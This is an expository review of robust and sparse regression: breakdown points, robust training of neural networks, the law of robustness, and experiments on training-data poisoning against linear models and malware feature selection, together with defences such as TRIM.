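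To see why, suppose that at most n − h rows are bad. At least h good rows remain, so a model with all coefficients at zero has an objective value of at most h times the largest squared response in the original data. Any model whose penalty alone exceeds this amount has a higher objective value than the zero model, so it cannot be the chosen fit. The absolute coefficients therefore add up to at most the largest squared response divided by λ. With one more bad row, every set of h rows includes a bad one, and a tamperer can pull the fit toward the bad rows by placing them all at the same distant point.

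Without the penalty, least trimmed squares has no unique solution when there are more coefficients than retained rows, and its breakdown point falls as predictors are added. The penalty also makes it easier to search for the best h rows. The algorithm fits a Lasso to three randomly chosen rows, keeps the h rows with the smallest residuals, refits, and repeats until the rows stop changing. It does this from many random starts, at least some of which must be free of bad rows. If a quarter of the rows are bad, three random rows are all good 42% of the time. The usual algorithm for plain least trimmed squares starts with as many rows as there are coefficients. With 20 coefficients, those rows are all good only 0.3% of the time.

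### Stable and useless models

A breakdown point that doesn't depend on the number of predictors is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because useless models that always predict zero or always predict 3 have an even higher one. Shin and Park (2026), in *Sparse Regression Distilled from a Single Robust Fit*, assign a breakdown point of (n + 1)/n, which is more than 100%, to rules that stay bounded whatever happens to the data, including these two.

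The same effect explains part of the high breakdown points of penalised methods. Smucler and Yohai (2015), in *Robust and Sparse Estimators for Linear Regression Models*, study the MM-Lasso, which combines a Lasso penalty with a bounded loss, one that stops growing once a residual is large enough. They prove that for a fixed penalty its breakdown point is at least 1 − 1/n, so the coefficients stay bounded even if all but one of the data points are corrupted. If the loss is at most 1 per point, the zero model has a total loss of at most n and no penalty, so a model whose penalty exceeds n can't be the minimiser, even if all the data are meaningless.

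The 50% ceiling on breakdown points doesn't apply to penalised estimates, because they don't shift fully with the data. If we add 100x to every response, least squares adds 100 to the slope, but a penalised method pulls the slope back towards zero. Smucler and Yohai concede that one could therefore call their breakdown results "rather vacuous". They also warn that an estimate can stay within bounds and still move a long way. In the five-point example with λ = 2, the argument for sparse least trimmed squares only limits the slope to at most 25/2 = 12.5, when the correct slope is 1.

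The breakdown point also doesn't measure failures in the opposite direction, when bad data push useful coefficients to zero. Alfons and colleagues observed this in simulations with 100 training rows. One design had 1,000 candidate predictors, of which 5 mattered, and another had 20,000, of which 10 mattered. They corrupted either the responses in 10% of the rows or both the responses and the predictors, and measured the typical prediction error on clean test data. The comparison included robust least angle regression, an earlier method that selects predictors using outlier-resistant correlations. The errors in the table's last row follow from the variances in the simulation designs.

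| Method | 1,000 predictors: clean | Bad responses | Bad responses and predictors | 20,000 predictors: clean | Bad responses | Bad responses and predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.62 | 2.56 | 2.53 | 1.43 | 5.19 | 5.57 |
| LAD-Lasso | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.17 | – | – | – |
| Robust least angle regression | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 1.54 | 2.53 | 3.34 |
| Sparse least trimmed squares | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 2.88 | 2.49 | 2.57 |
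| True coefficients | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always predicting zero | 3.01 | 3.01 | 3.01 | 5.79 | 5.79 | 5.79 |

With 10% of the rows corrupted, the Lasso did only slightly better than a model that ignores the data. When both responses and predictors were corrupted, it missed 71% of the relevant predictors in the smaller design and 83% in the larger one. The true model was sparse in both designs, which should have suited the Lasso.

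The corruption barely affected sparse least trimmed squares, but with 20,000 predictors the method's error on clean data was twice the Lasso's. Its breakdown point was about 25% in both designs, so the number of candidate predictors affected its accuracy but not its formal robustness. However, when Alfons and colleagues varied how far the responses deviated in a tight cluster of bad rows, the method's error rose sharply at an intermediate setting and then fell again, presumably because the most extreme rows are the easiest to trim.

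They also compared the methods on real data, predicting the level of a protein in 59 cancer cell lines from 22,283 gene-expression measurements. The Lasso selected 52 genes and had a prediction error of 1.06, sparse least trimmed squares selected 33 with an error of 0.72, and robust least angle regression selected 18 with an error of 0.94. The sparsest model was therefore not the most accurate. The Lasso and sparse least trimmed squares had only three genes in common, and the trimmed fit flagged 13 of the 59 cell lines as outliers. The comparison is somewhat biased towards trimming because the error measure leaves out the largest quarter of the errors. Also, nothing in the data establishes that the measurements for the 13 flagged cell lines were wrong.

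### When two predictors are interchangeable

Even a training row with no extreme values can change which predictors a sparse model uses. A fitting procedure has good uniform stability if removing any one training row changes the loss at any possible test point by only a small amount. Xu and colleagues cite a result that, for ridge, the largest possible change shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training rows, and they prove that for the Lasso it need not shrink as n grows.

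Their proof uses duplicated predictors, and a small example shows the mechanism. Suppose the training data consist of 100 copies each of three rows, in which both predictors and the response are all 1, all 2 or all 3. Since the two predictors are identical, the fit depends only on the sum of their coefficients. A Lasso with a suitable penalty makes this sum 0.9, but putting 0.9 on the first predictor, 0.9 on the second, or any split in between are equally good solutions.

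If we add one row in which the first predictor is 0, the second is 3 and the response is 0, any weight on the second predictor causes an error in that row. The Lasso therefore puts all 0.9 on the first predictor and predicts 0 there. Without the row, the Lasso may put all 0.9 on the second predictor, and it then predicts 2.7 for the same case. One row out of 301 causes the whole difference, and adding a million copies of the other rows would not reduce it.

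Ridge has no such ties, because the sum of two squares is smallest when the two coefficients are equal. With a penalty of 200 times the sum of the squared coefficients and without the extra row, ridge gives each predictor a coefficient of 0.467 and predicts 1.40 for the disputed case. Adding the row changes the prediction to 1.37. This gap shrinks towards zero as the number of other rows and the penalty grow together.

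Exact ties are rare in real data, and the proof allows the Lasso to break them in the most damaging way. But even if the Lasso split the weight evenly, there would still be a jump from 0 to 1.35. Near-ties are also common. Total floor area and above-ground floor area are almost the same for houses without basements, and if two such columns predict price almost equally well, one sale can determine which one the model keeps. Predictions for most houses would hardly change, but those for houses with large basements could change a lot. The coefficients would also give an assessor a different explanation of the same prices.

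Xu and colleagues call this a "no-free-lunch" theorem and conclude that sparsity and stability contradict each other. *Generalization Bounds for High-dimensional M-estimation under Sparsity Constraint* (Yuan and Li, 2020) shows that the conflict can disappear in some datasets. For models with a fixed maximum number of non-zero coefficients, stability depends on selecting the same predictors after one row changes. This happens with high probability if the relevant coefficients are large enough compared with the noise, and the loss then changes by an amount of order 1/n, much as it does for ridge.

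That result applies to ordinary variation between samples from the same source, but a tamperer's rows don't come from that source. Ridge's stability also doesn't make it resistant to outliers, because the bound of order 1/n assumes data within a limited range. An error large enough to fall outside that range, like the response of 2,005 in the five-point example, can move the ridge slope arbitrarily far.

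### Combining sparsity with a resistant fit

Several methods since 2013 have paired a sparse model with a fitting criterion that resists outliers. Shin and Park review sparse least trimmed squares, the MM-Lasso, PENSE (2019) and an adaptive version of PENSE from 2023. PENSE adds a mixture of the ridge and Lasso penalties to a robust measure of the residuals' spread.

The most literal form of parsimony is best subset selection, which allows at most t non-zero coefficients and picks the combination with the smallest squared error. *Robust Multi-Model Subset Selection* (Christidis and Cohen Freue, 2025) shows that the breakdown point of best subset selection is also 1/n. Limiting the number of predictors does not limit the size of their coefficients. If the method instead minimises the sum of the h smallest squared residuals, its breakdown point is (n − h + 1)/n, provided that h is large enough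 for the number of selected predictors.

Here parsimony does increase the tolerance for bad rows. With 100 rows and many candidate predictors, the strictest reading of the condition requires h to be at least 55 for models with 5 predictors and at least 70 for models with 20. The highest guaranteed breakdown point is therefore 46% for the smaller models and 31% for the larger ones. It does not depend on the total number of candidates. This result is also less open to the objection that it is vacuous, because the method has no penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero.

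Small models have another advantage when errors affect individual entries and not whole rows. If 2% of the entries in a table are wrong at random, a row with 80 predictors has only a 20% chance of being free of errors, while a row with 5 has a 90% chance. With 80 predictors, trimming whole rows cannot work because most rows contain an error. Christidis and Cohen Freue therefore average several small models, each with its own predictors and selection of rows, so that a wrong entry affects only the models that use its column. They claim this protection only for low rates of such errors. The protection also depends on how the method selects the predictors, since bad entries can influence the selection.

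### The tuning step

The theorems about breakdown points take the penalty as given, but analysts usually choose it from the data. A common method is cross-validation, which splits the data into blocks, leaves out each block in turn, fits the model to the rest, and keeps the penalty that gives the smallest squared prediction errors on the omitted blocks. If 99 good rows have errors of about 1 and one bad row has an error of about 1,000, the good rows contribute about 99 to the total squared error and the bad row about 1,000,000. The choice of penalty then depends almost entirely on how well each candidate predicts the bad row. If a penalty close to zero predicts that row best, the bound for sparse least trimmed squares becomes too large to be useful, because it divides by the penalty, λ.

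Smucler and Yohai therefore warn that their method's breakdown point can fall below the theoretical value when cross-validation sets the penalty, and they call for a robust measure of the prediction errors. Alfons and colleagues suggest leaving out the largest prediction errors, in the same proportion as in the fit. Choosing the amount of trimming from the data is similarly risky. When h = n, nothing is trimmed and trimmed subset selection is the same as ordinary best subset selection. Christidis and Cohen Freue note that if cross-validation chooses h, how well the method resists outliers depends on the data.

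An outlier can also affect a Lasso through data preparation. Analysts normally divide each predictor by its standard deviation before fitting, so that the penalty does not depend on units. In the five-point example, typing 50 instead of 5 raises the predictor's standard deviation from 1.4 to 19, which makes the penalty on the same slope about 13 times as heavy. Alfons and colleagues avoid this by recalculating the means and standard deviations from the retained rows at every step.

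Shin and Park first fit a robust model with all the predictors, then fit a sparse model to the robust model's predictions instead of the original responses. A false response can affect the coefficients only through the first fit, but it can also influence how many predictors the sparse model keeps. They prove that the sparse model withstands at least as many false responses as the robust model, whichever penalty the tuning step selects from their list, but the proof assumes that the predictor values are correct. The first fit also fails without warning when there are too many predictors for the number of rows, so in those cases the method has to discard some predictors beforehand.

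They tested the method on data about superconducting materials, with 81 slopes in the full model. Its predictions remained stable when they shifted some of the training responses, but the model was hardly sparse, keeping 67 to 69 slopes on average. Stronger penalties reduced it to between 12 and 14 slopes but made its predictions visibly less accurate.

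## Theory: model size and fitting every training point

A straight line cannot pass through a hundred scattered points, so a fitted line is a compromise between them. A more flexible model may be able to match every training response exactly, which machine-learning researchers call interpolation. If it does, it matches the wrong responses too. The effect on its other predictions depends on how it fills the gaps between the points.

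This example reuses the five points on the line y = x but raises the middle response from 3 to 23. One way to interpolate is to join neighbouring points with straight segments and extend the last segment beyond x = 5. Another is to fit a degree-four polynomial, a single smooth curve with five coefficients. The table shows how far each prediction lies from the true value.

| Model | x = 1.5 | x = 3 | x = 4.5 | x = 6 |
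|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares line | +4 | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Straight segments | 0 | +20 | 0 | 0 |
| Polynomial of degree four | −10.9 | +20 | −10.9 | +200 |

The error shifts all of the line's predictions slightly. The segments reproduce it in full at x = 3 but are wrong only between 2 and 4. The polynomial also reproduces it in full, and it distorts predictions elsewhere far more than the segments do. Both interpolating curves have five adjustable numbers, so we cannot tell from the parameter count whether the damage stays local.

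The leverages also imply that the full error of 20 carries over to the prediction at the bad point, x = 3. Leverages sum to the number of parameters and none can exceed 1, so with five parameters and five points, each equals 1.

A robust loss doesn't solve this by itself. A curve through every point has residuals of zero, so its total is zero under squared, absolute or Huber's loss, and no other curve can have a lower total. Trimming with h = 4 only produces a tie between the line y = x and the polynomial through all five points. Both have a trimmed loss of zero and both are polynomials of degree at most four, so the fitting procedure could return either.

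### Breakdown in regression networks

Neural networks are the usual example of models this flexible. A network computes its prediction in layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. The weights are the parameters, and training changes them in many small steps, each intended to reduce the loss.

Werner (2022), in *Global quantitative robustness of regression feed-forward neural networks*, shows that a single bad response value can make the weights of a network trained by least squares arbitrarily large. Its breakdown point is therefore 1/n, the same as for a least-squares line. Adding a penalty on the weights doesn't help, because a large enough error outweighs any fixed penalty. Werner also does not count early stopping as a defence, since any method looks stable if it stops before learning anything.

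He claims the same breakdown point for Huber's loss and for training that caps the size of each step, arguing that a capped pull still adds up over unlimited steps. This part of the argument is weaker because it leaves out the opposing pull of the good points, which kept the Huber line from moving in the earlier example even when the bad response rose to 2,005. But the conclusion does hold for a network that can interpolate. It can fit the bad response and every good one at once, so the good points don't pull it back.

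If training discards the n − h largest pulls at every step, Werner's breakdown point rises to (n − h + 1)/n. This result assumes that the tamperer finishes before training starts. Someone who controls half the responses and can see the network's predictions during training could keep those responses just above the current predictions. Those responses would then have some of the smallest errors, and the procedure would discard good points instead. False predictor values are harder to analyse, since an extreme value can make the weights extremely large or switch a unit off, depending on the starting weights.

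Ghosh and Jana (2026), in *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*, change the loss itself. A divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and they choose the weights that minimise one between the data and the assumed model. If the errors are normally distributed, a point with residual r, measured in units of the estimated error spread σ, pulls on the fit in proportion to

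r · exp(−βr²/2).

At β = 0 this is least squares. At β = 0.5 the pull peaks when r is about 1.4 and falls to about 0.01 at r = 5, compared with 5 under least squares. The method is therefore related to the redescending losses. Ghosh and Jana prove that least-squares training has a breakdown point of zero in large samples, while their method reaches the maximum of 50% for every β above 0 and up to 1. They also show that the influence function for a false response is bounded for every positive β.

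Because the guarantee holds for every positive β, it gives an analyst no basis for choosing one. At β = 0.01 the pull keeps growing until r = 10, so quite large errors would still distort the fit. The 50% also applies only "at the assumed model", meaning that the good data follow the pattern and error distribution the analyst assumed. It is also a large-sample result for a network with a fixed number of parameters, and in the limit such a network has far too few parameters to fit every noisy point. The tie-breaking problem returns in a worse form for a network that can interpolate, because at any given σ the fit with the lowest loss passes through every point, including the wrong ones.

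### Limiting the function as well as the loss

In *Outlier-robust neural network training*, Okuno and Yagishita (2023) start from the problem that networks trained with robust losses still fit outliers. They note that the breakdown proof for sparse least trimmed squares extends easily to nonlinear models, so a trimmed loss with a penalty on the weights keeps a network's weights finite. In a linear model, stable coefficients mean stable predictions, but a network's output can have a tall, narrow peak at each bad point even when its weights stay finite.

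They therefore judge breakdown by the fitted function, following a 1992 proposal by Stromberg and Ruppert. With one predictor, the variation of a function f is

C(f) = ∫ |f⁽ᵏ⁾(x)|^q dx,

where f⁽ᵏ⁾ is the kth derivative and the analyst chooses k and q. With k = 1 this measures how much the function rises and falls, and with k = 2 how much it bends. The functional breakdown point is the smallest share of replaced data points that can make the variation infinite. To keep it high, they minimise the trimmed loss divided by 2n, plus λC(f).

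They prove that the functional breakdown point is then at least (n − h + 1)/n. The proof is the same as for sparse least trimmed squares, with variation in place of coefficients. If at most n − h points are bad, λC(f) for the fitted function is at most half the largest squared response in the original data.

As with the penalised linear methods, a guarantee that the variation stays finite is weak. In the five-point example with λ = 0.001, the value used in most of the paper's experiments, the argument only shows that the variation is at most 12,500. For comparison, the line y = x has a variation of 4 between x = 1 and x = 5 when k = 1 and q = 2. With k = 2, a straight line has no variation however steep it is, so a line that tilts without limit would not count as breakdown under this version of the breakdown point.

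The example shows why the method needs both parts. Trimming alone leaves y = x tied with the curve through the bad point. The variation term breaks the tie, since with k = 2 only y = x has zero variation and passes through four of the points. Without trimming, however, the fit approaches the least-squares line as λ grows, and that line is 4 too high everywhere.

Okuno and Yagishita found the same pattern with a network of three layers of 100 units (about 20,600 parameters). They trained it on 100 points from a wavy surface with two predictors. The surface ranges from −1 to 1, but they set three of the responses to about 5. With the trimmed loss alone, the network was accurate in most places but had sharp peaks near the outliers, and its mean squared error on clean test data was 0.187. With the variation limit alone, the outliers distorted predictions across the whole surface and the error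 was 0.356. With both, the error was 0.064.

They also compared methods on this surface and three others, with five runs each. Tukey's loss in the table is a redescending loss.

| Method | Checkered wave | Volcano | Stripes | Flat plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, Huber's loss | 0.124 | 0.130 | 0.498 | 0.001 |
| Network, Huber's loss | 0.634 | 1.031 | 0.488 | 0.043 |
| Network, Tukey's loss | 0.458 | 0.413 | 0.304 | 0.017 |
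| Network, trimmed loss and variation limit (k = 2) | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.119 | 0.007 |

Linear regression cannot represent the first three surfaces, but on two of them it beat both networks that relied on a robust loss alone. Those networks' results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 on the checkered wave. The full method did best on every curved surface but did worse than linear regression on the plane, where a linear model is the correct one.

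The comparison on real data included only networks. Okuno and Yagishita shifted 5% of the training responses by two standard deviations in three small datasets. For car fuel consumption, their method's errors were between 0.21 and 0.23, while the other robust methods had errors of at least 0.75. On liver data, a method that repeatedly drops the worst-fitting points did better than theirs. None of these datasets had more than five predictors, so it is still unclear how well the variation limit works with hundreds.

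This is the clearest theoretical case in which simplicity and a robust loss are both necessary. Simplicity here means low flexibility. The network keeps all 20,600 parameters, but the variation term restricts the functions it can fit with them.

### The law of robustness

Another line of theory seems to support the opposite approach. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) prove in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that a model needs a huge number of parameters to fit noisy data very closely and still be smooth. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the most the prediction can change per unit of distance between two inputs. If the constant is small, altering an input slightly cannot change the prediction much.

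Suppose there are n training points with d predictors each, and the model has p parameters. Let σ² be the noise level, the average variance of the response among cases with identical predictors. If the mean squared training error is at most σ² − ε, then with high probability

Lip(f) ≥ a constant × (ε/σ) × √(nd/p),

apart from logarithmic factors. With 10,000 points and 100 predictors, the square root is 10 for a model with 10,000 parameters and 1 for a model with a million. To keep the Lipschitz constant from growing with the data, p has to be of order nd, which is d times as many parameters as interpolation alone usually takes.

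The theorem requires some noise, parameters of limited size, and predictions that change smoothly with the parameters. It also requires the inputs to satisfy isoperimetry, or to be a mixture of groups that do. Isoperimetry means that any smooth function of the inputs is almost constant:

P(|f(x) − E f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt² / (2cL²)),

where L is the function's Lipschitz constant and c is a constant. Normal distributions and uniform distributions on a sphere have this property when d is large.

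The proof first bounds the probability that a single fixed function fits random labels of 1 and −1. By isoperimetry, a smooth function rarely takes both values, so the chance that it fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A collection of N such functions contains a good fit only if log N is at least about nd/L². With p parameters, log N is roughly p, so L ≥ √(nd/p).

The bound still applies to a large network with most of its weights set to zero, but the number of non-zero weights, s, essentially takes the place of p. Stopping training once the error has fallen to the noise level avoids the bound, because the theorem doesn't apply to a model that leaves the noise unfitted.

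Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with earlier experiments on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, in which networks had to classify images correctly despite small changes designed to fool them. Accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. If the images effectively have between 15 and 150 dimensions, the law predicts that networks need roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative, partly because the experiments measured accuracy on new images, while the law concerns training error.

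### Weaker assumptions and new data

Real inputs need not satisfy isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, allow any distribution in a bounded space and prove a lower bound of order √(n/p) on the Lipschitz constant. The bound no longer includes the factor d, so a number of parameters of order n might be enough. They stress that a large model is necessary for a smooth fit but not sufficient.

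They also prove a bound of order n^(1/d) that holds for models of any size. Many points in few dimensions lie close together, so even an enormous model has to be steep to reproduce the noise in neighbouring responses. For 10,000 points, n^(1/d) is 100 with two predictors but only 1.1 with a hundred.

Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to performance on new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take up this question, measuring the worst squared error when someone can move each input by a distance of up to ρ. They show that the average of this error on new data exceeds its average on the training data by at least

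σ² − (√R + Lρ)²,

where R is the ordinary training error and L is the Lipschitz constant. With σ² = 0.25, R = 0.04, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. Halving L raises this minimum to about 0.19. A smoother function keeps the training error low when inputs move, but the error on new data cannot fall below the noise level.

In the general analysis, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is still of order n^(1/d). For functions with small robust losses, it also depends on ρ. Neither bound depends on the number of parameters, which, according to the paper, enters only with an extra assumption such as isoperimetry. The law therefore carries over only in part, because fitting the noise still does harm on new data, but this work doesn't show that more parameters reduce that harm. The results are purely theoretical so far.

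### When only a complex classifier is robust

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives examples in which robustness requires complexity even when the model fits no noise. In one example, each case belongs to class 1 or −1, and each of its many predictors equals the class with probability 0.51 and its opposite otherwise. A simple linear rule adds up the predictors and takes the sign. With 100,000 predictors, the sum is typically about 2,000 in the right direction, give or take a few hundred, so the rule is almost never wrong.

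If an attacker can shift every predictor by up to 0.5, the sum can move by 50,000 and the rule fails. Nakkiran proves that no linear rule has negligible error under this attack, however many predictors there are, whereas the simple rule's error without an attack shrinks towards zero as predictors are added. But rounding each predictor to the nearer of 1 and −1 before adding undoes the attack completely. A linear rule that uses a single predictor also withstands the attack, since a shift of 0.5 cannot change the predictor's sign, but it is wrong 49% of the time anyway. Using fewer predictors reduces the attacker's influence here but loses nearly all the accuracy.

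Rounding is a small addition, so Nakkiran constructs a more extreme case. The correct answer is an extremely complicated function of a long string of zeros and ones, and one extra predictor contains the answer as a faint signal. A very simple rule that reads this predictor is always correct. If an attacker can erase the signal, a rule can do better than guessing only by computing the complicated function, which takes exponential time. Nakkiran concedes that such functions are unlikely to occur in nature, and the example shows only that the simple rule and the one that withstands the attack can differ this much in complexity.

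### What a smooth model does with a wrong label

These results concern evasion, so they do not contradict the case for limiting flexibility. Nakkiran's attacker changes inputs at prediction time, and his examples involve no training data. The law of robustness also concerns sensitivity to input changes, and it applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level. A model that predicts the same number for every case has one parameter and a Lipschitz constant of zero, but it doesn't violate the law because it doesn't fit the noise.

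Bubeck and Sellke use an example to show that about nd parameters can be enough for a smooth model to fit every training point. In high dimensions, random points on a sphere are almost certainly at least 1 apart. Their model places a smooth bump around each training point, with a height equal to that point's response, and predicts zero everywhere else. Storing the n points and their responses takes n(d + 1) numbers. The model fully meets the law's standard for smoothness, but it reproduces every false response exactly.

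A smoother model spreads the error from a false response over a larger region. Suppose a tamperer changes a label from −1 to 1 and a model with Lipschitz constant L interpolates the data. At a distance r from that point, the prediction is at least 1 − Lr, so it has the wrong sign everywhere within a distance of 1/L. That radius is 0.1 when L is 10 and 1 when L is 1. The larger, smoother model that the law calls for resists small changes to the input partly because it gives the same wrong answer at all the neighbouring points.

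Okuno and Yagishita's networks benefit from smoothness because the trimmed loss lets them miss the bad points. If a model must fit every point, smoothness cannot remove the error at a bad one. None of these theorems shows that a larger model resists corrupted training data. Experiments with deliberately wrong labels can test whether large networks do so in practice.

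## Experiments: poisoned training data in linear regression and feature selection

The theorems about breakdown assume a tamperer can use any values, but someone would soon notice a reported house price of a trillion dollars. Poisoning experiments measure how much damage an attacker can do with values within the normal range. Many use linear models, so they also show whether a penalty or a sparse model helps in practice.

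### How a poisoning experiment works

The researchers train a model on clean data, retrain it with planted points added, and compare the two models' errors on clean test data. They first decide what the attacker knows. In the harshest setting, the attacker knows the training data, the predictors and the fitting procedure. A more realistic attacker knows the procedure but has to use surrogate data, meaning similar cases from the same source. The researchers also set a budget, the share of the training set that the attacker may plant (rarely above 20%), and a permitted range for each value.

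Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, write the attacker's aim as an optimisation with two levels:

choose D_p to maximise W(D′, θ_p), where θ_p minimises L(D ∪ D_p, θ).

D is the clean training data, D_p is the set of planted points, and L is the modeller's fitting criterion. W is the error on clean data D′. The inner level is ordinary model fitting, which the attacker doesn't control. At the outer level, the attacker chooses the points, anticipating how they will change the fitted model.

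For example, suppose an attacker may add one point to the five points on the line y = x, and both of its values must lie between 1 and 5. A point at (3, 5) raises the fitted line by 1/3 everywhere, so the mean squared error at the genuine points is 0.11. A point at (5, 1) combines the largest possible error with an extreme predictor value, where leverage is highest. It changes the fitted line to y = 0.5x + 1 and increases the mean squared error to 0.75. The most damaging points are in the corners of the permitted range, although neither of their values is unusual on its own.

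With hundreds of predictors and dozens of planted points, there are too many combinations to try them all. The attacks start from altered copies of real cases and adjust them step by step in whichever direction increases the damage. This search can miss the worst combination, so the results are lower bounds on the damage an attacker could do. They also don't give the smallest number of points that would flip a particular prediction, which takes a different calculation.

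### Malware detection

In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (2015), Xiao, Biggio and colleagues attacked linear models that separate malicious PDF files from harmless ones. The predictors were counts of 114 keywords that describe a file's structure, each capped at 20 because an attacker could otherwise have gained unlimited influence by repeating a keyword. The researchers trained each model on 300 files, tested it on 5,000 others, and averaged the results over five random splits.

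The experiments compared the Lasso, ridge and the elastic net, which combines the penalties of the other two. The attacker could choose the keyword counts of the planted files but not their labels. Adding 75 planted files to the original 300, so that they made up 20% of the training set, raised the Lasso's error rate from about 2% to about 20%. Ridge and the elastic net did only slightly better. Copying random files and reversing their labels did much less damage, so the harm came mainly from the careful choice of keyword counts.

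The attack had a more striking effect on which keywords the models relied on. Xiao and colleagues took the k keywords with the largest coefficients before and after the attack and counted the number r that appeared in both lists. They then corrected for chance with the index

(rd − k²) / (k(d − k)),

where d is the total number of keywords. The index is 1 for identical lists and 0 for the overlap that random choice would produce. With k = 30 and d = 114, random lists share about 8 keywords.

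The Lasso's index fell almost to zero when chosen files were planted in the training set, even when they made up less than 5% of it, or at most 15 files added to 300. An analyst using the resulting model to learn what distinguishes malware would have seen a nearly random list of features. The Lasso's selection can also be unstable without an attacker when predictors are nearly interchangeable.

Ridge's ranking of the keywords held up better. Xiao and colleagues suggest this is because ridge spreads its weight over more predictors, so each training point has less influence on the ranking. They also argue that the Lasso's usual advantage does not carry over to attacks. Sparsity makes a model vary less from one random sample to the next but introduces some systematic error, or bias. Poisoning adds to that bias because the planted points all shift the model in the same direction.

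### Damage in linear regression

In regression, an attacker can also choose the false response from a continuous range. Jagielski and colleagues used this freedom to attack least squares, ridge, the Lasso and the elastic net. They tested the attacks on models that predicted patients' doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on loans, and house prices, each from a separate dataset. The house data are a subset of the Ames sales, with 275 predictors after the categories were encoded as separate columns. The researchers took 1,400 records from each dataset, used a third for training, and scaled every variable to between 0 and 1.

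The table shows the Lasso's mean squared error on test data for an attack adapted from the malware study and for the most damaging of the new attacks.

| Data | Attack | 12% planted | 16% planted | 20% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Adapted from Xiao and colleagues | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Loans | Most damaging | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| House prices | Adapted from Xiao and colleagues | 0.034 | 0.047 | 0.054 |
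| House prices | Most damaging | 0.369 | 0.369 | 0.369 |

On this scale, a rule that predicts 0.5 for every house cannot have a mean squared error above 0.25. The poisoned Lasso's error was 0.369, so it did worse than a model that uses no information about the houses. The error had already reached this level with 12% planted points, and planting more did not increase it.

Poisoning harmed the loan model far less. Jagielski and colleagues point out that its error was already high on clean data because interest rates do not follow a linear pattern. They suggest that planted points do more harm when the genuine points lie close to the fitted model, because an attacker then has more room to place points far from it. Across all their experiments, poisoning increased error by a factor of at most 156.

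### Does ridge suffer less?

In the malware study, ridge had a slight advantage in accuracy and a larger one in the stability of its ranking. In the warfarin data, however, ridge did worse than the Lasso by most measures. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the median change in a patient's predicted dose was 151% under ridge and 139% under the Lasso. For the worst-affected tenth of patients, the changes were at least 460% under ridge and 359% under the Lasso. Ridge's predictions changed less than the Lasso's only among the least affected quarter of patients.

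In *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020) compared all four linear models under the 2018 attack and a new attack of their own, and added a dataset on bicycle hire. They report these mean squared errors with 20% poisoned training data.

| Data | Attack | Least squares | Ridge | Lasso | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 2018 | 0.055 | 0.070 | 0.085 | 0.040 |
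| House prices | 2020 | 0.070 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| Loans | 2018 | 0.061 | 0.043 | 0.062 | 0.032 |
| Loans | 2020 | 0.081 | 0.095 | 0.094 | 0.091 |
| Warfarin | 2018 | 0.077 | 0.134 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Warfarin | 2020 | 0.100 | 0.145 | 0.140 | 0.110 |
| Bicycle hire | 2018 | 0.040 | 0.036 | 0.049 | 0.041 |
| Bicycle hire | 2020 | 0.160 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.157 |

The elastic net had the lowest error on three of the four datasets under the older attack, but plain least squares, which has no penalty, did under the newer one. The ranking of the models therefore depends on the attack, and neither small coefficients nor a sparse model gave reliable protection. This fits the theory, since the Lasso has the same breakdown point as least squares.

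Part of the increase in error under the newer attack may come from the planted points themselves, because the attack tries to increase the error over the whole training set, including those points. Two searches for the worst case can also give very different results. Wen and colleagues' version of the 2018 attack gave the Lasso an error of 0.085 on the house data, while Jagielski and colleagues had reported 0.369 at the same budget.

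### Why older robust methods failed

On the house data, the attack multiplied ridge's error by 60. Jagielski and colleagues tried several existing defences against it. Regression with Huber's loss raised the error to 3.3 times that of undefended ridge. A method from spam filtering, which rejects training points that seem to reduce accuracy on a small validation sample, increased the error by 18%. RANSAC, which fits models to random subsets of the data and looks for one that fits most points closely, reduced the error, but only to 4.7 times that of the clean model.

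Jagielski and colleagues attribute these failures to the planted points resembling the genuine data and so not looking like outliers. Leverage probably explains the failure of Huber's loss better. Each planted value resembles genuine data when taken separately, but Jagielski and colleagues also found that the most effective points lie near the corners of the permitted range, where the combination of values can be very unusual. Such points have high leverage, and Huber's loss offers no protection against them.

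Their own defence, TRIM, uses a trimmed loss and works much like sparse least trimmed squares. It keeps as many points as there are genuine ones, n, and so discards as many as the attacker planted, p.

A short argument shows what this achieves. The n genuine points are one of the sets that TRIM could keep, so the best set has a loss no higher than theirs. At most p of the points in that set are planted, so at least n − p are genuine. Their squared errors add up to no more than n times the clean loss, and their mean squared error is therefore at most

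n / (n − p) × the clean model's training loss.

With 400 genuine points and 100 planted ones, the factor is 1.33. The guarantee covers only 300 of the genuine points, and the other 100 could include every large house in the data. It also holds only if the algorithm finds the best set, and TRIM can stop at a worse one.

In the experiments, TRIM did better than this bound guarantees. Its error was at most 1% higher than the clean model's for both ridge and the Lasso on all three datasets, and it took about 0.02 seconds. For the Lasso on house prices, the error was 6.4% lower than without an attack, presumably because TRIM also discarded some genuine outliers.

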